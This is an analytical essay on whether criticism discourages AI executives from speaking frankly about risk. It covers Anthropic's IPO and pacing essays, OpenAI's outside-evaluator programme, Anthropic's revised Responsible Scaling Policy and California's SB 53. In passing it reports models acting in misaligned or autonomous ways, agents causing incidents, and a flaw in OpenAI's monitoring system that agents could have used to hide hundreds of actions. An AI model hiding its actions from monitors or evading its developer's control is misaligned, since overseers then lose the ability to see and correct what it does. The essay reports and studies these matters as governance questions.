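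Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors. The first is that Anthropic's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and downplays the danger "quite a lot".

Both descriptions can be accurate. A company about to sell shares has good reason to disclose every danger it can think of, since investors may sue over one it left out, but it has much less reason to tell them which of the 88 worries its chief executive most.

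Eleven days after the shares began trading on November 19, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had also postponed its next system's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, and had adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable because he believed people could build AI safely, but he added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

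After three years of having his remarks quoted against him, and after a stock market listing, Dario Amodei, the head of one of the largest AI companies, was publishing warnings, a forecast and a conditional plan. That is good evidence against a lasting chill across the industry, but Amodei may be freer to speak than most executives because he has less to fear from investors than an executive they can outvote. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that he and his six co-founders were to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

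### Who gains from a warning?

Many critics think these warnings are good for business. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the September essay, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion potential market. He accepts that the concern might be genuine but still doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. A Hacker News commenter dismissed the June essay as "regulatory capture propaganda", an attempt to get rules that would shut out competitors.

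Investors weren't put off. By the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations to them, they had ordered about six times as many shares as the company was offering (NDTV Profit). Each founder planned to sell roughly $250 million of stock (Mint).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar case about the November essay. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines. The piece concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei.

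If warnings are profitable, the ones from 2026 are weaker evidence than they first appear that criticism isn't discouraging frank talk. Fear of criticism should suppress remarks that hurt the speaker, but executives would keep making profitable ones however harshly critics treated them. Stronger evidence comes from statements that look bad for Anthropic, such as Amodei's admission that its own agents had caused incidents. In October he also wrote that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead as a result. A cynic can answer that even this advertises how powerful Mythos is.

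Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, so outsiders can't confirm that it slipped. But the author believes the date did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This supports the argument for enforcement, because a hostile reader who doubted Amodei's essay accepted much the same claim in a document for which the company could be sued.

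Other critics attack executives for warning and then proposing too little. After the November essay, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and said that laws were better than blog posts (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Executives who say that a technology could cause a catastrophe can expect to be asked why they are building it. Zuckerberg gets asked that less often, which gives executives a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to broken promises.

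### Altman's promise to let in outside evaluators

The first step in Amodei's September plan was for each leading company to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Altman said OpenAI would do it too.

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.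 The evaluators couldn't disclose the redacted material on their own.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They would get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Apollo's team of six would stay for four months and publish two reports. The redaction terms were better than in the summer, because OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not findings that were merely unflattering, and Apollo could explain how any redactions affected its conclusions.

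Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the programme alongside Altman's words and quoted researchers who thought it fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

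Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but judged that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented it as a way of honouring the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration, and didn't mention Altman's commitment.

People tracked the promise, and OpenAI hadn't kept it by the end of November. It is less clear whether Altman had broken it, because he gave no deadline and OpenAI called the programme a first phase. Nothing shows that he was insincere in September, so he may well meet the truthfulness standard. OpenAI does worse on the explanation standard, because it defended the limits without admitting that they fell short of what he had said.

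OpenAI may have had understandable reasons for the limits. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. California also sued OpenAI that week over what the state called a loss of control in the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), so anything an assessor published might end up in court. If these were its reasons, OpenAI could have said so.

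Anthropic has drawn less criticism than OpenAI, but the critics who examined OpenAI's terms line by line focused mostly on OpenAI. Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, though this is the company's own account.

Musk was in the easiest position, because "Dario is right" doesn't commit xAI to any action. Altman named a specific measure and faced weeks of criticism when OpenAI delivered only part of it. Other executives comparing the two cases might conclude that agreeing with a proposal is safer than adopting it.

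### Why an executive might go quiet

Fear of being held to a remark is only one of several things that could make an executive speak more cautiously. Each would probably affect different people at different times and make different kinds of remarks disappear first.

| Possible cause | When and where speech should change | What should go first |
|---|---|---|
| New administration | From January 2025, at companies that want federal support | Calls for regulation |
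| Commercial interest | Around funding rounds and large contracts | Warnings that alarm customers or investors |
| Securities law | In the months before a listing | Forecasts and plans outside the prospectus |
| Personal safety | After threats or violence, mostly among famous executives | Frightening language |
| Changed beliefs | When new evidence arrives, at several companies at once | Old estimates, with reasons for the new ones |
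| Accusations of fearmongering | After public ridicule | Probabilities and disaster scenarios |
| Fear of being held to one's words | After critics attack an abandoned plan | Conditional plans, with estimates surviving longer |

The new administration is a good explanation for Altman's testimony in May 2025, when he opposed a requirement for government approval. That January, he had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project. But Amodei criticised the Paris summit as a "missed opportunity" a few weeks after Trump took office. And in September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown just after Altman had endorsed one. Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto.

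Commercial interest also fits the 2025 testimony, much of which was a case for more investment. But critics use the same motive to explain why Amodei sounded alarmed in 2026. An explanation that covers both reassurance and alarm isn't much use unless someone can predict which one will benefit a company. Perhaps a company that needs permission to build data centres gains from sounding reassuring, while one that sells itself on safety gains from sounding worried. That could be tested, but two chief executives are too small a sample.

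Securities law can't explain Altman's shift, since OpenAI wasn't listed or close to listing in early 2025. Anthropic is the better test, because it had already submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus when Amodei published his September forecast (Outlook India). He published it even though the safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Legal caution may still have had some effect, because investors read about the training delay among the risk factors in October, while Amodei didn't feature it in an essay until after the listing.

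Concern for his safety probably affected what Altman said in public for a while. In April 2026, after an attack on his home, he called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". It would be unfair to treat this request as evidence that critics had silenced him by quoting him. The attack came almost a year after "The Gentle Singularity", so it can't have caused the change in 2025. Within five months of the attack, he had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

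Changed beliefs are the best explanation for the events of 2026. Leaders of rival companies, with different investors and different politics, all supported a slower pace within weeks of learning more about the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei named the attack as one of his reasons. The milder tone of 2025 might have been sincere too. By then more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and no catastrophe had followed. Outsiders can't verify what Altman believed, but this record could have made him less worried, even though it is weak evidence about the danger from much stronger systems.

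Accusations of fearmongering seem to affect how Amodei presents his warnings. He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and "doomerism", and he begins both pacing essays with the diseases that AI might cure. In September he wrote about his father, who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds these openings frustrating and thinks that Amodei feels obliged to write them. Amodei still goes on to give the warnings, so the accusations seem to have lengthened his essays more than they have reduced his candour.

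If the remaining explanation, the pledge standard, were the main cause, executives would drop conditional plans well before they dropped estimates, because nobody can break an estimate. Altman's warnings instead became milder in 2025, while OpenAI kept stating a condition for deploying superintelligent systems, and in 2026 he volunteered a new and fairly specific promise. Amodei kept both his estimates and his plans. The clearest example in the predicted direction is Anthropic's early 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a written policy rather than an informal remark.

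The way executives word their plans shows some sign of the pledge standard. The imaginary executive on the podcast tied her plan to a test result, which outsiders could at least try to check. Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, and only Anthropic can say what it believes. Many of his larger proposals depend on other people. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but would pace frontier development only if the rest of the industry did.

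The plans that Anthropic adopted alone are specific but small. Its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to consider for every leading company, and it doesn't apply to safety and security work. An executive who feared the pledge standard would make plans like these, with short delays at her own company and conditions that only she can judge, but so would an executive who didn't know what her company would face in a year.

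## Two disputes over what Anthropic had committed itself to

In 2022 several people came away from conversations with Anthropic believing that it would avoid pushing AI capabilities forward, but it later built some of the most capable models in the world. From 2023 many others believed that it would stop training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped the language about stopping in February 2026. Both times critics accused it of breaking a promise, and some of its staff answered that it had never made one, at least in the form the critics remembered.

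### Who heard what about the frontier

The frontier, here, means the most capable models available at a given time. People who worry about catastrophic risk would rather no company advanced it quickly, because a model that beats its rivals gives those rivals a reason to hurry. Accounts of what Anthropic planned to do about this differ:

| Listener | Where the impression came from | What they took away |
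|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic | Amodei | A commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" |
| Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI | A talk with Amodei in October 2022 | Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones |
| Prospective investors | A leaked pitch deck | The companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch |
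| Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic | Looking into the company before he joined | Anthropic would think carefully about releases, but had no rule against advancing the frontier |

The evidence that Anthropic made a commitment is thin. *Anthropic AI made the right call* attributes the claim to Moskovitz and notes that nobody has quotations from the senior staff who supposedly gave other people the same idea. A writer on the forum LessWrong who saw Moskovitz's own post says it is no longer online. Anthropic had written in a blog post that it didn't wish to advance the rate of AI progress, and Amodei had suggested the same on podcasts. A critic who went back through the podcasts conceded that Amodei had never ruled out pushing the frontier.

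When an executive gives reassurance in private, a few listeners may get a clearer answer than the public does, but they have little evidence of what was said if the company later gives a different account.

The pitch deck looks like the opposite of what Amodei told Gwern, but Gwern saw no direct contradiction. He thought a company could keep its best models for its own research, sell the second-best, and still be so far ahead that newcomers gave up. Another commenter doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that planned never to sell its best product.

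### The release of Claude 3

Claude 1 and Claude 2 were consistent with what Gwern had understood, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as setting "new industry benchmarks", with the largest version, Opus, ahead of its peers on most common tests. This surprised people who thought Anthropic had agreed to hold back, and started the dispute.

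Even then it wasn't obvious that Opus had advanced the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4 than for the version it had compared with Opus. One forum user compiled the results and found that the newer version scored higher than Opus on every test with results for both. The user concluded that Opus didn't substantially advance the frontier, but after working with it for a day decided that it did, at least a little, because it was better at coding and mathematics than its scores suggested. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic "sort of" advanced the frontier at first and later did so indisputably.

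Hubinger replied that he had never had the impression the critics described. He wrote that before he joined, Anthropic's strategy had seemed to be timing releases carefully and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. By 2024 the RSP had replaced this with a more explicit strategy, under which Anthropic would build and release models as fast as its safeguards allowed.

Other employees told a LessWrong writer at a social event that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities in practice a couple of years earlier. If so, Moskovitz and Gwern may have understood the plan fairly well before it changed. One outsider guessed that it changed around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out and competition became fierce.

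On this reading, Amodei could have been sincere in October 2022 and would meet the truthfulness standard. But the explanation standard would also have required Anthropic to announce the change, which the first RSP didn't do clearly. Some readers concluded that Anthropic now felt free to advance the frontier so long as its safeguards kept up, while others still believed the company would stay behind the frontier.

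### Keeping the benefit of an impression

The critics' main argument is that a company can attract investors and recruits because people believe it is holding back, and later answer that it never strictly promised to. It then gets the benefits of a promise without the risk of breaking one. In economic terms, its remarks are cheap talk that listeners have mistaken for something more reliable. The critics can make this argument without proving that Amodei promised anything.

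Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did benefit. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about their working there. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed in 2026 that talk of not pushing the frontier had helped the company recruit people who cared about safety, and thought it had mattered more than the RSP. He had no obvious reason to concede this if it weren't true. The evidence that such talk helped Anthropic raise money is weaker. Moskovitz believed the assurance and invested, but that doesn't establish that he invested because of it.

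It would be unfair to hold a company to every impression people form of it, because hopeful listeners could then create promises that nobody made. One commenter argued that no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would keep such a promise for long. The commenter suggested that anyone who had believed it should check which of their other beliefs about people rested mainly on wishful thinking.

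A narrower rule seems fairer, under which a company should correct people if it knows they are relying on a mistaken idea of its plans and it benefits from the mistake. This resembles Scanlon's view that someone who has led others to expect something may sometimes meet the resulting duty by warning them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should at least have known what people believed, and he saw no sign that anyone there tried to correct those beliefs.

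### Would a clarification have helped?

A LessWrong thread that grew out of the quarrel contains an argument for going easier on Anthropic. On this view, critics had inferred a solemn promise from a couple of people's impressions of conversations with Amodei and one offhand line from a blog post, and had even written a song about the line. It would be nice if Anthropic explained what it had meant, but critics had treated the information it did release with such hostility that nobody could blame it for keeping quiet. According to this argument, trust usually breaks down because each side repeatedly hurts the other in small ways until one of them stops talking.

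This is a claim about a chilling effect, and an unusually specific one, because the missing speech is a clarification that critics themselves wanted.

Other people in the thread thought the argument was backwards. They believed a company building something it considers potentially catastrophic owes the public its reasons, even if the public is impolite. They also doubted that so many people could have accidentally made the same mistake in Anthropic's favour over several years.

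The dates also count against the argument. Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022, and Claude 3 came out in March 2024. Anthropic had 17 months to correct the impression before any public quarrel about Claude 3 began, so fear of that quarrel can't explain why it didn't.

Fear of criticism better explains Anthropic's silence afterwards. Under the pledge standard, silence was probably its safest choice. If Anthropic had written that it never promised anything, critics would have accused it of rewriting history. If it had written that it had once planned to hold back but changed its mind, they could have called the change a breach.

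Several critics asked for less than that standard implies. One drafted the sort of statement they would have liked from Anthropic, which apologised for the misunderstanding and described how the company would avoid another. Another wanted companies to make more "changeable commitments", where a company promises to follow a policy until it clearly tells everyone that the policy has changed. The same commenter thought it useful for companies to share vague intentions too, so outsiders could learn how they think, provided nobody got annoyed when the intentions came to nothing.

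Two years later Anthropic tried something close to a changeable commitment, over a much more important change.

### The promise to pause

Before the revision, Anthropic presented its RSP as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. GovAI explains that the commitment always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

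Anthropic previously started with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Under Version 3, released on February 24, 2026, it starts with looser requirements and will tighten them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but dropped a set of promises about more capable models, including a promise to protect model weights from theft by governments. The new policy only recommends that protection for the industry as a whole.

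### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the general idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the new version the next month. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which makes him Dario Amodei's brother-in-law.

He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never one of his main goals. He hoped that companies would work hard on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they had published, and that governments might later write the standard into law.

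He thinks this worked when the target was difficult but achievable. Anthropic wanted to stop people from using jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, to get help with chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation from busy people in many departments, and he believes the company's protection would have been weaker without something very much like the RSP. He is less sure that the result justified all the effort.

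Anthropic also published a report on those safeguards. Afterwards, when staff considered changing one of them, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked that this discouraged but did not forbid changes that increased risk. This is one of the most direct descriptions of how the explanation standard works inside an AI company.

The next set of requirements was much harder to meet. People generally understood the RSP to require Anthropic to protect models' weights from state-backed hackers once the models reached certain capabilities, such as speeding up AI research dramatically. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the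 models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

A technical finding about one model could have stopped the company's main work, so he felt a lot of pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track.

He thinks the public would gain little from a pause in return. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince anyone else that it is dangerous. A company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and its rivals would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which a company would be right to pause alone, but he doesn't trust himself to specify them in advance.

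### Two kinds of pressure

Karnofsky's account mixes two effects that bear differently on whether critics discourage frank talk.

The pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments came from the rule itself, and such a rule can distort an assessment even if no critic ever quotes anyone. In Kartik's model, penalties improve communication because they apply to false reports. The old RSP heavily penalized one conclusion whether it was true or false. That put Anthropic closer to the position of Morris's adviser, who loses credibility for announcing 1 even when she is right.

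Critics made the rule harder to change. Karnofsky says he would have started with a far less ambitious policy if he had seen revisions as the critics do. It is harder to say whether the public would have lost anything. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, a more modest first policy would have been more accurate, and the prospect of criticism would have prevented a misleading assurance. Karnofsky credits the RSP with real improvements, but he attributes them to its achievable targets, which a modest policy could have kept. The public would lose something if authors who feared criticism also dropped ambitious targets they sincerely meant to reach. The worked example on penalties suggests that this is most likely when even sincere authors expect to revise their plans.

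Karnofsky's evidence also gives the critics some support. If everyone at Anthropic had assumed that the company could rewrite the rule whenever it liked, nobody would have worried much about triggering it. The pressure he felt suggests that the promise had some force. He also says that revising the policy was slow and took a lot of effort, so the claim that Anthropic could change it at any time doesn't match his experience.

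### What replaced the promise

Karnofsky thought the old RSP was meant to do too many things at once. Version 3 separates the safeguards Anthropic believes the whole industry would need from what Anthropic plans to do itself. It also introduces two kinds of public document.

Anthropic is to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months. According to GovAI, these reports cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any internal ones that the company decides could pose significant additional risks. Each report assesses the overall risk and how much Anthropic's own models add to it, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in these reports, because they only have to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and no longer have to show that the company has met a standard.

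The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a list of safety goals Anthropic means to achieve over the coming months and years. One is to start highly ambitious research projects on security. The goals can change, and Anthropic says they are "no hard commitments", though it says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. It also says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it failed to reach it.

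Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews still give staff a strong incentive. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly backed a goal, and he hopes the Roadmap will work the same way.

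That is a reasonable answer when a company's leaders want better safeguards but its departments have other priorities, because a public goal can get people to cooperate. But outsiders who supported the old policy often worried that the leaders themselves would change their minds when safety became expensive, and a goal that those leaders can revise gives little protection against that. Mowshowitz accepts that aspirations make a company more likely to act, but thinks they do little to hold it to a plan it has decided to abandon.

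### What staff had told people

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Many of these conversations came about because he was asking about the frontier assurance. He says employees disputed that Anthropic had ever made that promise and told him to hold the company to the RSP instead, since it was an explicit commitment. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments to him he found clear and consistent.

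Karnofsky replied that such claims probably had some truth to them, but that he was surprised how few people specified who had promised what. He had mostly seen people cite one exchange involving Hubinger.

In that exchange, somebody complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear, and he called such complaints lazy. After the revision, he said he had only defended the clarity of the conditions and had never claimed that they couldn't change. His reading fits the complaint he was answering, but someone told that a company had committed to pausing under stated conditions would not naturally conclude that it might delete them.

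Thomas thought that critics had taken this quotation out of context, but he agreed with their wider complaint. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he said that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those responsible. Critics now have the old text, at least one public exchange and an admission from a current employee, which is a much better record than in the frontier dispute, where people were mostly comparing memories.

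Some people objected to the size of the change. A LessWrong commenter said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but few would have predicted that it would remove the central promise to pause. Some people had chosen careers because of that promise. Karnofsky answered that he had worked on other projects that changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of this one could change.

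Habryka would have preferred a conditional promise from the start. He argued that if Anthropic meant it would pause only if other companies adopted similar policies, it could have written that. Yet he thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like the company to stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks it would be odd to do so merely because of the RSP.

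Another complaint was about timing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. Thomas said there had been no single moment. Staff had been able to see early discussion of something like version 3 since January 2025, and a fairly similar draft for at least three months before the release. So someone deciding during 2025 whether to join Anthropic could have relied on a promise that people inside already knew might be dropped. The draft was not yet a decision, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the changes only "very recently", but Anthropic could still have told outsiders that it was reconsidering.

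### What the company got for explaining itself

Anthropic did better under the explanation standard this time. It announced the change before any model had made it necessary, and Karnofsky published a long account of his reasons. He had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to use the exception, but feared that rivals would then conclude that companies drop safety commitments as soon as keeping them becomes inconvenient.

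The response was mixed. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for telling people in advance, but argued at length that they should now trust the company less. GovAI's reviewers were somewhat negative at first and became more positive as they studied the policy. They concluded that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it wouldn't honour. Thomas had predicted that critics would focus on the broken commitment and say too little about whether the new policy was any good. Mowshowitz admitted that most people would do this, and saved his own detailed review for a separate post.

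Critics also told Anthropic to stop using the word "committed". When Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that the company was committed to doing at least as well as its competitors if they handled catastrophic risk properly, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had just shown it could back out. He and Habryka thought "intending" would be the accurate word. If staff took this advice, they would sound less reassuring, but listeners would know better what to expect, so the result would be hard to call a chilling effect.

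Many critics thought Anthropic's leaders should have said more. One commenter wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of treating the lack of political will as unchangeable. Amodei's essay of September 2026 partly did this. GovAI argued more mildly that a company that can't act safely alone should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has argued that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and enforce safe practices.

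Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The training delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in November might qualify, although it is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required.

### Weighing the testimony

Karnofsky has personal, professional and probably financial reasons to defend the revision, and some commenters on his post thought others should have mentioned the money. But parts of his account are awkward for Anthropic, because the company sells itself on careful risk assessment and one of its employees is describing heavy pressure to reach convenient conclusions. He says he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but someone working under that pressure may not be the best judge of whether it affected him.

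Most of Karnofsky's account concerns a written rule rather than informal remarks, but he also wrote that he had a private document describing when he thought Anthropic should pause alone, and that he might turn it into a public piece later. This comes closer to the loss that defenders of informal speech worry about, because outsiders would want to read a senior insider's conditional plan and the pledge standard would likely discourage people from publishing one. However, he didn't say that fear of criticism had kept him from publishing the document. His stated reason for not turning such ideas into commitments was that he had little confidence that he could specify the right conditions.

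The angriest argument about Anthropic's promises prompted some unusually candid writing by its staff. Karnofsky described design flaws and distorted incentives, and Thomas admitted poor judgement. They may be less cautious than their colleagues, and they wrote when the promise was no longer in force and candour carried less risk. Even so, if criticism reliably silenced people at Anthropic, it would probably have done so then.

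### Testing whether the reports are franker

Karnofsky predicts that staff will assess risk more honestly now that an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a pause. Outsiders can partly check this, but a more worrying report wouldn't prove him right, because models are becoming more capable and reports should become more worrying even if staff are no more honest than before.

A better comparison would hold capability roughly constant. Researchers could ask whether Anthropic now acknowledges a danger on evidence it would previously have called inconclusive. They could also give outside reviewers the unredacted evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusions as the company. Karnofsky wrote in February that an external review of the first report was under way. The policy requires such a review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.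 Otherwise, as GovAI points out, the company is assessing its own work.

The new system can also give Anthropic's staff a reason to understate risk, because the company may justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve any report that relies partly on this argument. GovAI also doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would alarm people as much as a pause would. Anthropic can more easily be honest about bad news when little happens as a result, but the lack of consequences may also make the news easier to ignore.

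## California's penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek fines from large AI companies that mislead people about catastrophic risk, under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Critics of Anthropic's new policy had no such power, though they could trust the company less. A company lawyer who wants to keep the chief executive off podcasts can now cite SB 53 as a reason.

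### What the clause forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their own models or how they manage it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they are following it.

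SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. They can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A smaller developer that makes the same misleading statement also breaks the law, but faces no fine under SB 53.

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The clause therefore probably doesn't cover an executive's prediction that people will slowly lose influence to machines over several decades, or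 remarks about AI in general or a rival's model.

Legislators didn't define "materially". In securities law, a misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court might adapt that test to the people who rely on statements about AI risk. Misstating the result of a safety test would then usually be material, though an error about its date rarely would. Some literally true remarks are also misleading, such as "we found no evidence of danger" from a company that barely looked for any.

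The law makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely believes her own reassurance but never asked the safety team about it could fail the second. The rule is close to the truthfulness standard, but it allows for reasonable mistakes. It is stricter on careless speakers than the securities safe harbour, which can protect a forecast unless the speaker knew it was false.

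The statute also leaves open who must prove good faith and reasonableness. If the company must prove them, its chief executive will want a record of why she believed what she said. She may have one for a prepared speech, but probably not for an answer she gave without preparation.

### How lawmakers softened it

The bill originally had no such exception. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the clause banned materially false or misleading statements outright. The bill's author agreed that month to a scale of fines that depended on what the company knew and how much danger it created. Here "danger" means a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe:

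| Violation | Maximum fine, July 2025 proposal | Maximum fine, final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without danger, or unknowing with danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Amendments in early September added the exception and replaced the scale with a single limit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists both among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. It describes the second as cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

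That is correct, but the cut helped only companies that knowingly and repeatedly created danger. A company that made a harmless, unknowing misstatement faced a maximum penalty a hundred times higher and lost the right to fix a first violation. The exception now protects that company if its mistake was reasonable. If the mistake was careless, the company faces harsher terms than under the July proposal, although a court that sets fines by severity would presumably fine it far less than the maximum.

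The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. In the parts of their letter that the committee reprinted, they worried about chilling innovation but didn't argue that executives would stop talking about risk. This is only weak evidence that they weren't worried about executives' silence, because they had just won the exception.

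### Whose statement is an interview?

SB 53 regulates statements by a developer, which in practice is a company, but it has no rule for deciding whose words count as the company's. Under ordinary legal principles, companies are usually responsible for what senior officers say in the course of their jobs. That very clearly includes a chief executive describing her company's safety tests on a podcast, and nothing in the clause limits it to written documents. Adding "speaking personally" probably wouldn't help her much, though it might if she were giving her own view of where the technology is heading. A junior researcher's post outside working hours is harder to classify. No court appears to have ruled on any of these cases.

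The company, not the executive, would pay the fine, so its lawyers have a reason to restrain her even when she would accept the risk herself.

Assuming that her interviews do count, the clause would treat different remarks very differently.

*"I think there's a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe."* This is about AI in general, so it probably falls outside the clause. The same remark about her own company's next model would probably fall inside it. Even then, an estimate reports what she believes, and informed people disagree so widely about these risks that a court would struggle to call 20% unreasonable. She would be in trouble if her emails showed that she privately put the figure at 1% and was exaggerating to impress customers.

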